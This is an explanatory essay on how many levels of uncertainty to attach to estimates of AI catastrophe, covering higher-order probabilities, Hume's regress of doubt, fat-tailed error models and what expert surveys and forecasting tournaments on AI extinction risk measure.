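# How many levels of uncertainty to put on an estimate of AI catastrophe

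## What it means to be unsure of a probability

Researchers and executives in artificial intelligence (AI) often express the danger they see in it as a single probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, informally called p(doom). "Doom" has no fixed meaning. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that some people mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Estimates differ enormously from person to person, and the people who give them are seldom sure of them. They may also be unsure how much to doubt them. Anyone who makes such an estimate, or acts on someone else's, has to decide how much of this doubt to write down.

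Suppose two people both put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5%. One has studied the question for years. The other has just heard it for the first time and picked a number that seemed low but plausible. If each had to make a single bet, they would accept the same odds. Most of us would still say they differ in some way that the 5% figure doesn't show.

*Knightian Uncertainty from a Bayesian perspective*, a literature review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retells a cleaner version of the puzzle from the philosopher Henry Kyburg. An urn holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion. Before the first draw, a person may well say that the chance of white is 50%. After 1,000 draws, 500 of them white, she says 50% again, but the next ball would now change her estimate much less. If she began by treating every proportion as equally likely, a white ball on the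 first draw moves her from 50% to 67%, while a white ball after the 1,000 draws moves her to 50.05%. Her later credence has more resilience, meaning that she expects new evidence to move it less.

But nobody has watched many civilizations build advanced AI, so years of reading about it are not much like 1,000 draws. Study can even increase doubt by turning up possibilities the dinner guest never thought of.

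### A probability for something that can happen only once

The 5% is a credence, meaning a person's degree of belief in a claim, which can guide bets and choices. It differs from a chance in the world, such as a loaded die's tendency to land on six, which we can estimate by throwing the die many times. Nobody can rerun this century to count how often AI causes a catastrophe, and perhaps no such frequency exists, so the 5% mostly expresses ignorance.

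John Maynard Keynes thought that in such cases there was nothing to calculate. His examples, in 1937, were the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead, and his verdict was "We simply do not know." People give credences to one-off events anyway, because they have to act before they know, and there is a way to find out what credence a person holds. *Knightian Uncertainty from a Bayesian perspective* defines it by comparison with a lottery of known odds. Imagine a button that rules out an AI catastrophe with probability *p* and otherwise makes one certain. Someone who would press it at *p* = 96% but refuse at 94% must think that the world has about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe without the button. Her credence in the catastrophe is then about 5%. (A bet for money would be a poor test, as nobody collects winnings after an extinction.)

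According to the review, her answer may shift with her mood, the wording of the question or whatever she read last, so an interval might describe her better than a point. The button is therefore only a partial answer to Keynes. A person who must choose will behave as if she had a number, or at least a range, but her choice does not show whether the number is any good.

### Probabilities of probabilities

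*Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (Pearl, 2013) compares an ordinary coin with one from the basement of an unscrupulous gambler. A person would give either coin a 50% probability of landing heads. But for the gambler's coin, Pearl supposes an 80% probability that it is fair, a 10% probability that it lands heads 60% of the time, and a 10% probability that it lands heads 40% of the time. These three are second-order probabilities, which a person gives to the possible values of another probability. Third-order probabilities are given to the possible values of second-order probabilities, and higher orders follow the same pattern.

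Averaging out means replacing a distribution of this kind by its mean. Say that the person who has studied AI risk for years gives equal weight to two values, 1% and 9%. Then

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5%.

She should use the mean, 5%, for a single bet, even though she is certain that neither of her two hypotheses yields that number. As Kyburg (2013) explains in *Higher Order Probabilities*, if her credence differed from the mean, a cunning bettor could take money from her whatever happened.

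To see how, suppose the event is a smaller AI disaster that everyone survives, so that bets can be settled, and suppose she says 7% despite giving equal weight to 1% and 9%. She will pay $7 for a ticket that is worth $100 if the disaster happens. Once she learns which hypothesis is right, but before the disaster can happen, she will sell the ticket back for $1 if it is the 1% hypothesis, losing $6, or for $9 if it is the 9% hypothesis, gaining $2. Because her weights are equal, she also considers an even $4 bet on the 1% hypothesis fair. If she makes that bet when she buys the ticket, she loses $2 overall whichever hypothesis is right.

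Taking the mean loses some information. Pearl describes a defective machine that produces 49% double-headed coins, 49% double-tailed coins and 2% fair ones. The probability of heads on the first toss is 50%, but the probability of two heads in a row is 49.5%, compared with 25% for a fair coin. The 50% alone isn't enough to work that out. If the first two tosses come up one head and one tail, the coin must be fair, so the probability of heads on the next toss is still 50%, but nearly all the doubt about that figure is gone.

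Pearl takes a similar medical example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. A new patient at a specialist clinic has a 10% chance of gastric cancer, based only on how common the disease is there. The doctor asks many questions before deciding anything. Afterwards the figure may still be 10%, but the doctor may now reasonably go ahead with an endoscopy, because further questions would hardly change it. Pearl adds a patient who refuses to answer any questions. Further questions won't change this patient's 10% either, yet nobody would call it more certain. Likewise, a guess about AI catastrophe is no firmer just because the evidence that could correct it will come late or never.

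### What the second probability is about

A range of 1% to 9% means little until the person giving it says what would make the figure 1% and what would make it 9%. In Pearl's account, being unsure of a probability means being aware of contingencies, each fairly likely, that would change it substantially if they turned out to be true.

A person's probability of an AI catastrophe may depend on facts about the technology that she doesn't know. For example, she might say 1% if alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, is easy and 9% if it is hard. Each figure is the credence she would have if she learned only that fact, not a chance in the sense of the loaded die.

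The spread may also reflect doubt about whether an argument is sound. She has read a case for expecting disaster, gives even odds that it holds up, and would say 9% if it does and 1% if it doesn't. Or the spread may reflect doubt about what she would believe after more thought. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes layers of argument: the objections that come to mind first, the common rejoinders, and the rejoinders to those. He had until recently been stuck on the first layer, then read further, and still felt "far too uncertain" to press any position on others. Someone at the first layer who knows that more layers exist can ask where she would probably end up and spread her belief over the possible answers.

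The width of the spread depends on which contingencies are considered. Pearl credits the statistician Bruno de Finetti with the warning that a clever choice of contingencies can produce any spread without changing the mean. The extreme case is to use the outcome itself as the contingency. Our expert could say that her probability will turn out to be 100% with weight 0.05 and 0% with weight 0.95, which averages to 5% and adds no information. Pearl's example is a hidden bell that rings if and only if a coin lands heads. Hearing the bell would reveal the outcome, but nobody becomes less confident in a fair coin's 50% on learning that the bell exists. Pearl therefore leaves out an event's consequences and counts its possible causes, along with other possible explanations of the evidence at hand. So if one forecaster reports 1% to 9% and another reports 4% to 6%, the first is not necessarily more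 doubtful, because the two may have considered different contingencies.

### Wrong numbers and wrong models

Many estimates of AI risk come from a model, in the loose sense of a chain of steps with a probability on each. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers that go into a model, assuming its structure is right. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the model, or the argument that produced the estimate, is right.

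Parameter uncertainty and model uncertainty both appear in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report that argues from a set of premises to a probability of catastrophe. The probability given to any one premise could be too high or too low, which is parameter uncertainty. The report also raises two "outside view" doubts. The whole picture feels to the author like "a very specific way things could go", and the people with whom the author discusses these issues most are friends and colleagues, heavily selected for being worried about them. Adjusting a single premise's probability would not resolve either doubt. These doubts suggest the estimate may be too high, but errors in the model could also make it too low. The report treats its estimates as lower bounds because a catastrophe could happen without all of the premises being true.

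People who work with a detailed model easily forget the second kind of doubt, because the model doesn't include it. *Knightian Uncertainty from a Bayesian perspective* quotes the writer John Gray on Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with two Nobel laureates among its founders, which failed after the Asian financial crisis and Russia's default on its debt. The fund's formula did not account for the possibility of such events, so more careful estimates of its inputs would not have helped. The review suggests reading Keynes as someone who thought that the probability of one's model being wrong is usually large.

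### The dispute of September 2026

In September 2026, the difference between a probability estimate and the confidence behind it became a subject of public dispute. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, backed Coxon and put the probability that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (quoted in Harford's *The problem with P(doom)*, 2026).

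Critics objected to the number. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called it "a hunch with a percent sign" and contrasted it with the odds of rain or of dying in a plane crash, which are based on long records. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that such figures are subjective credences, "built mostly from priors and judgment", and that stating one in public implies expertise and evidence. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, similarly said that the 10% to 20% estimate given by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, rested on neither science nor research.

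Hinton largely agrees. Scribner quotes him telling CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". In *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), the Chinese outlet 字母榜 reports that he replied to Huang that he was not predicting anything. He gave a number to show that the risk is serious, though nobody knows how serious. A 10% chance of a car overturning would similarly be enough to keep people out of it.

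Gold's description of these figures is accurate and close to the definition of a credence. But it does not show that 10% is too high, because 0.1% would also be a hunch, with no better record behind it. The objection is stronger when it is about what listeners may infer. In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, Valentine (2026) imagines a financial adviser who puts the chance of a client's portfolio going bust at 0.05% and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the adviser had sincerely believed the figure, because people expect an expert's probability to come from a well-understood procedure.

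Axios said that inside a laboratory a 10% p(doom) "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology", while people outside hear the sort of warning that Boeing's head of safety might give before takeoff. Averaging allows both readings. A person may say 10% because every method she has tried gives about 10%, or because she gives 80% weight to a risk of 1% and 20% weight to a risk of 46%, which averages to 10%. Describing the risk without numbers avoids false precision but is even less specific. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano supported the warning by speaking of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI, which a listener could take to mean 2% or 40%.

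### An estimate of the error is also an estimate

Our expert can publish her doubt along with her estimate of 5% by adding that she gives equal weight to 1% and 9%. But she judged those weights much as she judged the 5%, and she could have judged differently. With a weight of 70% on the lower value, her mean would be 3.4%, and with 70% on the higher value, it would be 6.6%. She can go up a level and divide her belief evenly between those two weightings, which brings her back to 5%. That result depends on her choosing an even division again, and she has no more evidence for this choice than for the first.

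Higher levels of uncertainty are also harder to check. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster who is 70% confident that the probability of rain is 30%. Anyone can test the 30% by counting how often it rains after many such forecasts, but it is much less clear what observation would test the 70%. For an AI catastrophe, even the first number can't be tested this way, because there is no series of repeated cases to count.

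Kyburg mentions writers who accepted an unending sequence of probabilities of probabilities. Writers disagree about whether such a sequence harms the original estimate. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) argues that anyone who stops the sequence faces a problem, because at some level there must be either a definite measure or an unmeasured uncertainty. If the measure is definite, why should it be certain when the probabilities beneath it are not? The higher level is no more reliable than the lower one, and a small error there can change a decision just as a small error in the first probability can. If our expert stops at the second level, she has to explain why she trusts her equal weights more than she trusted her 5%. She would face the same problem at the third level.

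## Whether further levels of doubt change the probability

If the levels above the second made no difference to her 5%, our expert would not need to decide where to stop. Whether they do depends on what she is unsure of. In the eighteenth century David Hume argued that repeated doubt would reduce any probability to nothing. Two philosophers have since shown that endless doubts about a yes-or-no claim usually leave it with a definite probability. But doubts about how widely outcomes vary can make extreme outcomes much more likely, as two writers on risk have shown.

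### Hume's shrinking probability

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume observes that even the best reasoners make mistakes. Merchants, for example, seldom rely on an accountant's skill alone, and build checks into their accounts. Anyone who judges something probable should likewise ask how reliable her judgment has been, and correct for it. But that correction is another judgment by the same fallible mind, so it needs correcting too. Hume held that every correction weakens the original belief, even when it favours the earlier judgment, because it is itself "founded only on probability". He concluded that nothing of the belief remains in the end, because no finite quantity can survive endless reductions.

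Hume gave no figures, but the simplest way to put numbers on his argument is to multiply probabilities. Suppose a person is 90% sure of a claim, 90% sure that she judged it properly, 90% sure of that second judgment, and so on. Multiplying two of these figures gives 81%, three give 73%, ten give 35%, twenty give 12% and fifty give about 0.5%. Someone might treat estimates of AI risk the same way, for instance by halving a 10% figure because they only half trust the person who gave it.

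The multiplication can't be right, because it would also lower the probability of the opposite claim. Our expert gives 5% to a catastrophe and 95% to there being none. Multiplying each by 90% ten times would reduce them to about 2% and 33%. These add up to only about 35%, but they should add up to 100% because one of the two claims must be true.

In *Skepticism about Reasoning* (2012), Roush, Allen and Herbert find two gaps in Hume's argument. First, we can know that a judgment may be wrong without knowing whether it is too high or too low. A person who doubts her belief and then doubts that doubt might regain some confidence. Second, even if every step lowered her confidence, the steps could get smaller. Confidence that starts at 90% and falls by 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, with each loss half the previous one, never drops below 70%. Roush and her co-authors reconstruct the argument in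 three ways. In all three, endless reflection may destroy a belief, leave it swinging up and down, or strengthen it, depending on facts about the particular case that cannot be derived from logic.

*Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise* defends Hume by denying that he was describing probabilities of probabilities. On this reading, a person who sees clouds and expects rain adds to her reasoning the thought that such expectations have usually come true, and then the thought that she has judged her own record fairly. Each addition lengthens the chain of ideas between the clouds and the rain, which makes the conclusion less convincing even when the added thought is reassuring.

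That may well be how conviction fades, but it gives her no reason to accept different odds on rain, and people want an estimate of AI catastrophe mostly to guide their choices. Hume did not expect anyone to stop believing things either. He wrote that after a second correction or so, the mind is under strain and its ideas grow faint, so further doubts have less effect.

### Savage's complaint

The statistician Leonard Savage objected to higher levels for another reason. People feel surer of some of their probabilities than of others, and in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) Savage admitted to "some temptation" to express this with second-order probabilities. But he thought the difficulties were insurmountable. One of them, which he credited to Max Woodbury, is that averaging out the second-order probabilities produces a single "composite" probability. This plays the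 same role as the original probability, so the second level achieves nothing. Savage added that a second level seems to lead to an endless hierarchy, which is hard to interpret and makes the theory less realistic.

Savage seems to have expected an endless hierarchy of probabilities to determine the original probability, although *An Endless Hierarchy of Probabilities* (Peijnenburg and Atkinson, 2011) places him beside Hume among those who thought it would not. Savage wrote that Woodbury's objection would apply to the endless hierarchy too, because the repeated averages would approach a limit, and he could hardly imagine an interpretable theory in which they did not. He did doubt that the levels were useful.

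For a single bet, he was right. But the spread matters for two tosses in a row, as with Pearl's double-headed and double-tailed coins.

### The term that Hume leaves out

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher raised a more recent version of Hume's worry. Suppose all we can say is that the probability is 0.9 that the probability is 0.9 that the probability of some claim is 0.9, and so on without end. Rescher concluded that we would "know effectively nothing" about the claim.

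Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, show that we can know a good deal, provided that we have one more number. Write p0 for the probability of the claim. One level up stands a statement about the claim, here "its probability is 0.9", and p1 is the probability that this statement is true. Let *a* be the probability of the claim if the statement is true, and *b* its probability if the statement is false. The claim can come true in either case, so an ordinary rule of probability gives

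p0 = *a* × p1 + *b* × (1 − p1) = *b* + (*a* − *b*) × p1.

The statement one level up is uncertain in its turn, and its probability depends in the same way on a statement above it:

p1 = *b* + (*a* − *b*) × p2.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg give each level its own probability function, so that a person can assert a probability at one level and doubt it at the next without contradicting herself. The values of *a* and *b* could differ from level to level, but the arithmetic is easier if they stay the same.

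Rescher's example sets *a* = 0.9 but does not specify *b*, so suppose *b* = 0.2. If we treat the first statement as certain, the claim has a probability of 90%. If we doubt that statement but treat the next one up as certain, p1 falls to 0.9 and p0 becomes 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 83%. Moving the certainty up another level gives 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.83 = 78%. The figure keeps falling, but by less each time, and it never goes below two thirds. The limit is given by the general formula *b* / (1 − *a* + *b*), here 0.2 / 0.3, which Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2020) restate in *Probability functions, belief functions and infinite regresses*.

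Each level multiplies the top statement's influence on the claim's probability by *a* − *b* = 0.7. After *n* levels, changing the top statement from certainly false to certainly true changes the claim's probability by at most 0.7 to the power *n*, so we need not treat the top statement as certain, or even as likely.

| Levels above the claim | Probability if the top statement is false | Probability if the top statement is true | Weight of the top level | Top statement true, but *b* = 0 |
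|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| 2 | 34% | 83% | 49% | 81% |
| 5 | 55% | 72% | 17% | 59% |
| 10 | 65% | 68% | 3% | 35% |
| 20 | 66.6% | 66.7% | 0.08% | 12% |
| Without end | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows Hume's result. Atkinson and Peijnenburg point out that he leaves out the second term of the rule, which contains *b*. This reduces the formula to p0 = *a* × p1, and repeating it gives the chain of multiplications that ends at zero. Leaving out *b* means assuming that the claim is certainly false whenever the statement above it is false. But if a person is wrong to call something 90% likely, the right figure might be 60% or 99%.

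The same mistake would distort an estimate of AI catastrophe. Suppose our expert has an argument that yields 5%, and she is 80% confident in it. Multiplying gives 4%, which assumes that a catastrophe is impossible if the argument is wrong. If she would say 15% without the argument, her credence should be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%. If she would say 1% without it, her credence should be 4.2%. She can't tell whether doubt about the argument should raise or lower her estimate until she considers what she would believe if the argument were wrong.

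*A Consistent Set of Infinite-Order Probabilities* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2013) uses a model of coin-making machines to answer the suspicion that endless levels of probability make no sense. Their later book also describes the model. With the numbers used here, one machine makes coins that land heads 90% of the time, and another makes coins that land heads 20% of the time. An assistant mixes coins from both machines in a pile, draws one and tosses it. The claim is that the coin will land heads, and the statement one level up is that it came from the 90% machine.

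A second pair of machines, with the same two biases, determines the mixture. If the assistant follows the 90% machine of this pair, 90% of her pile comes from the first pair's 90% machine, and her coin has an 83% chance of landing heads. If she follows the 20% machine, the chance is 34%. A third pair can determine which machine of the second pair she follows, and so on. Each new pair adds a level of uncertainty and has less effect on her coin's chance of landing heads.

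### What the fading depends on

The answer of two thirds comes entirely from *a* and *b*, and the calculation takes both as known. With *a* at 0.9, the limit is 50% if *b* is 0.1 and 75% if *b* is 0.3, the value that Atkinson and Peijnenburg use in their own example. So with endless levels, nobody has to guess the probability at the top, but somebody still has to judge how strongly each level bears on the one below. Atkinson and Peijnenburg accept that a critic can question the values of *a* and *b* too, which starts new chains of doubt that branch off from the first. They argue that the influence of distant points also fades in the resulting network.

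In exceptional cases, the top level still matters however many levels there are. This happens when each level almost completely settles the one below, and does so more completely further up. If the difference between *a* and *b* is 3/4 at the first level, 8/9 at the second, 15/16 at the third and so on, the product of these fractions approaches one half, so the top level always keeps at least half its weight. Doubts about AI risk don't seem likely to behave like this. Our expert's opinion of her own judgment is some evidence about whether her argument holds up, but it comes nowhere near settling the matter, and her opinion of that opinion should be weaker evidence still.

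In practice, it matters more how slowly the higher levels can fade. Atkinson and Peijnenburg note that anyone who can say how much error she will tolerate can work out where to stop. Bringing the weight of the top below one percentage point takes four levels if the difference is 0.3, thirteen if it is 0.7, and 44 if it is 0.9. Few people could describe even four levels of doubt about AI. If the difference is 0.7, someone who stops after two levels because higher ones fade away leaves 49% of the weight on a number she hasn't examined. She would do better to ask how much the next level bears on the one she has reached, and to stop if it hardly does.

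She also shouldn't apply the formula to a credence that already allows for her being wrong, because that would count the same doubt twice. If she reached the 5% after considering how her argument might fail, it corresponds to p0, not *a*.

### Averaging rival answers

A person can also add levels of doubt by averaging. Suppose our expert estimates the risk at 1% when she defers to a group of specialists and 9% when she works through the arguments herself. She needs weights to combine the two figures, but the two methods also give different weights. The specialists would put 70% of the weight on their own figure, for an average of 3.4%, while by her own reasoning she would put 70% on hers, for an average of 6.6%.

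She now has two averages, which are closer together than the original estimates. If each method again puts 70% of the weight on its own average and 30% on the other, the results are 4.4% and 5.6%. Another round gives 4.7% and 5.3%. The gap shrinks by 60% each time and both figures approach 5%, so she can calculate where an endless series of rounds would lead.

This works because each method gives some weight to the other. If each gave itself all the weight, the figures would stay at 1% and 9%. They could also fail to meet if the weight each method gave the other shrank quickly enough from round to round. Where they meet depends on the weights. If her own reasoning gave itself only 60% of the weight while the specialists still gave themselves 70%, the figures would meet at 4.4%.

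An average always lies within the range of the numbers being averaged. If both methods make the same mistake and the right answer is 30%, outside that range, no number of rounds will produce it. The formula with *a* and *b* has the same limitation, since its limit always lies between *a* and *b*.

### Doubt about the size of a harm

All these results concern a claim that is either true or false. But many questions about AI concern amounts, such as how many people an accident will kill or how much money a failure will cost. Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, begin with a regress much like Hume's, in which every error rate is itself an estimate. However, they apply the doubt to the spread of possible outcomes, where it accumulates.

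They start with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, whose mean is known. Its standard deviation, σ, measures how far outcomes typically fall from the mean. Suppose that σ is uncertain, with even odds that it should be larger or smaller by a proportion *e*. The average value of σ stays the same, but the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, does not. On average it is now

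½ × (1 + *e*)²σ² + ½ × (1 − *e*)²σ² = (1 + *e*²)σ².

If the error is 10%, the high and low values are 1.1 and 0.9. Their squares, 1.21 and 0.81, average 1.01 because squaring adds more to the high value than it takes from the low one. Adding an error of the same proportion to the error itself multiplies the variance by 1 + *e*² again, so after *n* levels the variance has grown by a factor of (1 + *e*²) to the power *n*. At 10%, it rises by 5% after five levels and 28% after 25, and it keeps growing without limit as levels are added.

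Rare outcomes become more likely much faster than the variance grows. A normal distribution gives a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million to an outcome more than five standard deviations above the mean. Five levels of 10% error multiply that chance by 146, to about 1 in 24,000. Roughly 70% of the new figure comes from just one of the 32 possible combinations of errors, the one in which σ was too low at every level and should have been 61% larger. With errors of 1%, five levels raise the chance by only 16%. (The captions of the paper's two tables are the wrong way round, and its text repeats the slip, so a reader could easily come away thinking that errors of 1% produce the 146-fold rise.)

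The outcome also depends on whether the error rate stays constant from level to level. Taleb and Cirillo work through a case in which it starts at 20% and each level's rate is nine tenths of the one before. As more levels are added, the variance settles at 1.23 times its original value. Extreme outcomes remain more common than in a normal distribution. The average fourth power of the distance from the mean, a measure that gives great weight to extremes, also stops growing, but at more than three times the normal value. In general, the variance settles if the squares of all the error rates add up to a finite number, and grows without limit if the rates shrink too slowly for that.

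If the error rate is 10% at every level of doubt, correcting σ upward at one level and downward at another multiplies it by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Over a thousand levels with equal numbers of each correction, σ shrinks to less than 1% of its starting value. The variance still grows, but only because a few increasingly rare combinations of corrections make σ enormous. The chance of an outcome more than five of the original standard deviations above the mean therefore rises for hundreds of levels and then falls toward zero. The growing variance is a poor reason to expect disaster, and mainly shows that nobody can sensibly hold the same proportional doubt at every level forever.

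Taleb and Cirillo allow a forecaster to stop after a few levels of uncertainty, provided she declares the stopping point as her own prior choice and not the result of a statistical method. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) sets the same condition. This is reasonable because the choice between a constant and a shrinking error rate matters so much, and data on errors about errors are unlikely to settle it.

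*The Regress of Uncertainty and the Forecasting Paradox* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2025) repeats the argument. It concludes that forecasts must allow for more extreme outcomes than past data show, and it names AI safety among the affected fields. The conclusion applies most directly to harms with no natural maximum. A death toll has one, since an accident cannot kill more people than are alive. Doubt can make tolls near that maximum more likely, but the variance of the toll can't grow without limit.

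### Why one kind of doubt cancels and the other accumulates

Atkinson and Peijnenburg find that higher levels of doubt matter less and less, while Taleb and Cirillo find that their effects can accumulate. Both results come from averaging, but of different quantities. Suppose our expert thinks her 5% could be off by a fifth in either direction, so that it should be 4% or 6%. If each of those could also be off by a fifth, the possibilities are 3.2%, 4.8%, 4.8% and 7.2%. Their average is still 5%, and it will be 5% after a hundred levels. The possible values spread out, but the credence for a single bet stays at 5% because a bet depends on the probability itself, not its square.

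She gets a different result if she calculates the probability from a spread. Suppose she defines a catastrophe as a loss above some threshold and calculates its probability from a normal distribution of losses with standard deviation σ. If the threshold is far above the mean, the probability rises more when σ goes up than it falls when σ goes down by the same amount, so doubt about σ raises the average probability. *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past* (2012) traces this bias to Jensen's inequality. When a result plotted against an uncertain quantity curves upward, the average result is higher than the result for the average quantity.

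The effect depends on how far away the line is. Five levels of 10% error multiplied the chance of 1 in 3.5 million by 146, but they raise a 5% chance of crossing the line only to about 5.3%. If the line is closer than about 1.4 standard deviations, the curve bends the other way, so doubt lowers the probability. A chance of 16% falls to about 14% if σ may be 50% larger or 50% smaller. The argument about errors on errors therefore matters little for someone who already puts the risk at 5% or 10%, but a lot for someone who calculates a risk of one in a million from a bell curve.

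So which result applies depends on how a person reached her estimate. If she weighed the considerations and settled on a credence that humanity will lose control of AI, adding levels of doubt with the same mean does not change that credence. An insurer who extrapolates from records of small AI failures to the chance of one that costs a trillion dollars has to average over the possible spreads before calculating that chance. Leaving out doubt about the spread will usually make the estimate too low.

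### Estimates close to zero

Taleb and Cirillo also make an argument about yes-or-no events. If someone estimates that the probability of an event is exactly zero, the estimate can be wrong only by being too low, because a probability can't be negative. Any allowance for error must therefore raise it.

They conclude that with an error of 1% the probability must be higher than 1%, which does not follow. If he gives equal weight to 0% and 1%, the average is 0.5%. But they are right that doubt raises the probability, and the formula with *a* and *b* also shows this. If *a* is zero, p0 = *b* × (1 − p1), which is above zero unless he is certain of his estimate or thinks the event impossible even if his estimate is wrong. The whole probability then comes from *b* × (1 − p1), the term that Hume leaves out.

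An estimate slightly above zero can go down, but hardly at all. Suppose that an argument puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. Its author gives 1% weight to the possibility that the argument is badly mistaken and that the figure should be 10%. His average is then

0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.11%,

which is eleven times the original. If he instead gives 1% weight to the possibility that the figure should be zero, the average falls only from 0.01% to 0.0099%. An error on the low side can add many times the original estimate, and an error on the high side can at most remove it.

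This doesn't justify repeatedly raising every small probability. If the 0.01% is already an average over the ways the argument might fail, it includes the allowance for error. The same reasoning applies to very high probabilities. If an argument makes catastrophe 99.9% likely, correcting an error in it could raise the estimate by at most 0.1 percentage points but could lower it by almost 100.

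## What surveys and tournaments on AI catastrophe measure

Our expert may want to compare her 5% with other people's estimates. Published figures run from below 0.1% to above 50%, partly because researchers have asked different people about different events with different deadlines. Before she compares her figure with any of them, she should find the answers to six questions:

1. What event does the figure describe?
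2. By what date would it happen?
3. What does the figure take for granted, such as rapid progress in AI?
4. Who answered, and how did the researchers find them?
5. If several people answered, is the figure their median, their mean or something else?
6. Did they forecast the event itself, or what other people would say about it?

Evan Hubinger answered most of these questions when he gave his estimate in September 2026. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at ">10%", stated no condition, and spoke for himself. His figure is a lower bound, so his best guess could be 11% or 40%. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, leaves out the ten-year deadline.

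### Events, deadlines and conditions

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that began in June 2025. The panel started with 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). It also includes members of the public and superforecasters, who are chosen for their record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel about two events that could each count as an AI catastrophe.

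The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. For a larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median expert's estimate for the same deadline was 1% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

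The estimates also depend on the deadline. With rapid progress, the median for the larger event was 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. With slow progress, it was 0.08%, 1% and 2%. So someone could accurately quote the same experts on the same event and report a figure as low as 0.08% or as high as 10%.

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. To get an overall risk from the two figures, our expert has to decide how likely each scenario is. If she gives 30% to rapid progress and 70% to slow, the risk by 2100 is

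0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%.

This is rough because it leaves out anything between slow and rapid, and because the median expert may be a different person under each condition.

Some well-known forecasts of human extinction cover every cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases as well as AI. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives median estimates of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100: 6% among domain experts and 1% among superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

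In February 2026, 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, answered a survey about the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. The question did not mention AI, though most respondents probably had AI in mind. Respondents also had different ideas of what disempowerment meant. One would not count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and not necessarily bad.

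People who disagree widely about the risk of one event by one deadline can almost agree about a different event and deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. They forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100, meaning extinction or the collapse of civilization. The sceptics' median forecast began at 0.10% and the concerned group's at 25%. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, still a 167-fold difference.

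The institute also asked them how likely a wider range of harms was over the next thousand years, adding large falls in population and very low well-being to extinction. The sceptics put the probability at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Both groups expected AI that outperforms humans in nearly all economically relevant fields to exist by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. Much of their disagreement was about timing, which our expert can't see from the figures for 2100 alone.

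### Who answers

The institute recruited the two groups for their disagreement, so the gap between 0.1% and 25% does not describe experts in general. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The institute found the concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good and often work on existential risk. The study may show why these people disagree, but not how common either view is.

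The summit's figures have a similar limit. People who think the danger is negligible seldom work on reducing it, so they were unlikely to attend. The published results also include only attendees who agreed to share their answers. Even within this group, estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

AI Impacts, a research group, has tried to survey AI researchers regardless of their opinions. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading journals and conferences, and 2,778 took part. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not its risks, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject little or very little gave the same median as everyone else, 5%, so enthusiasts for AI safety can't have produced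 that median. It is harder to know how the 85% of invitees who didn't take part would have answered.

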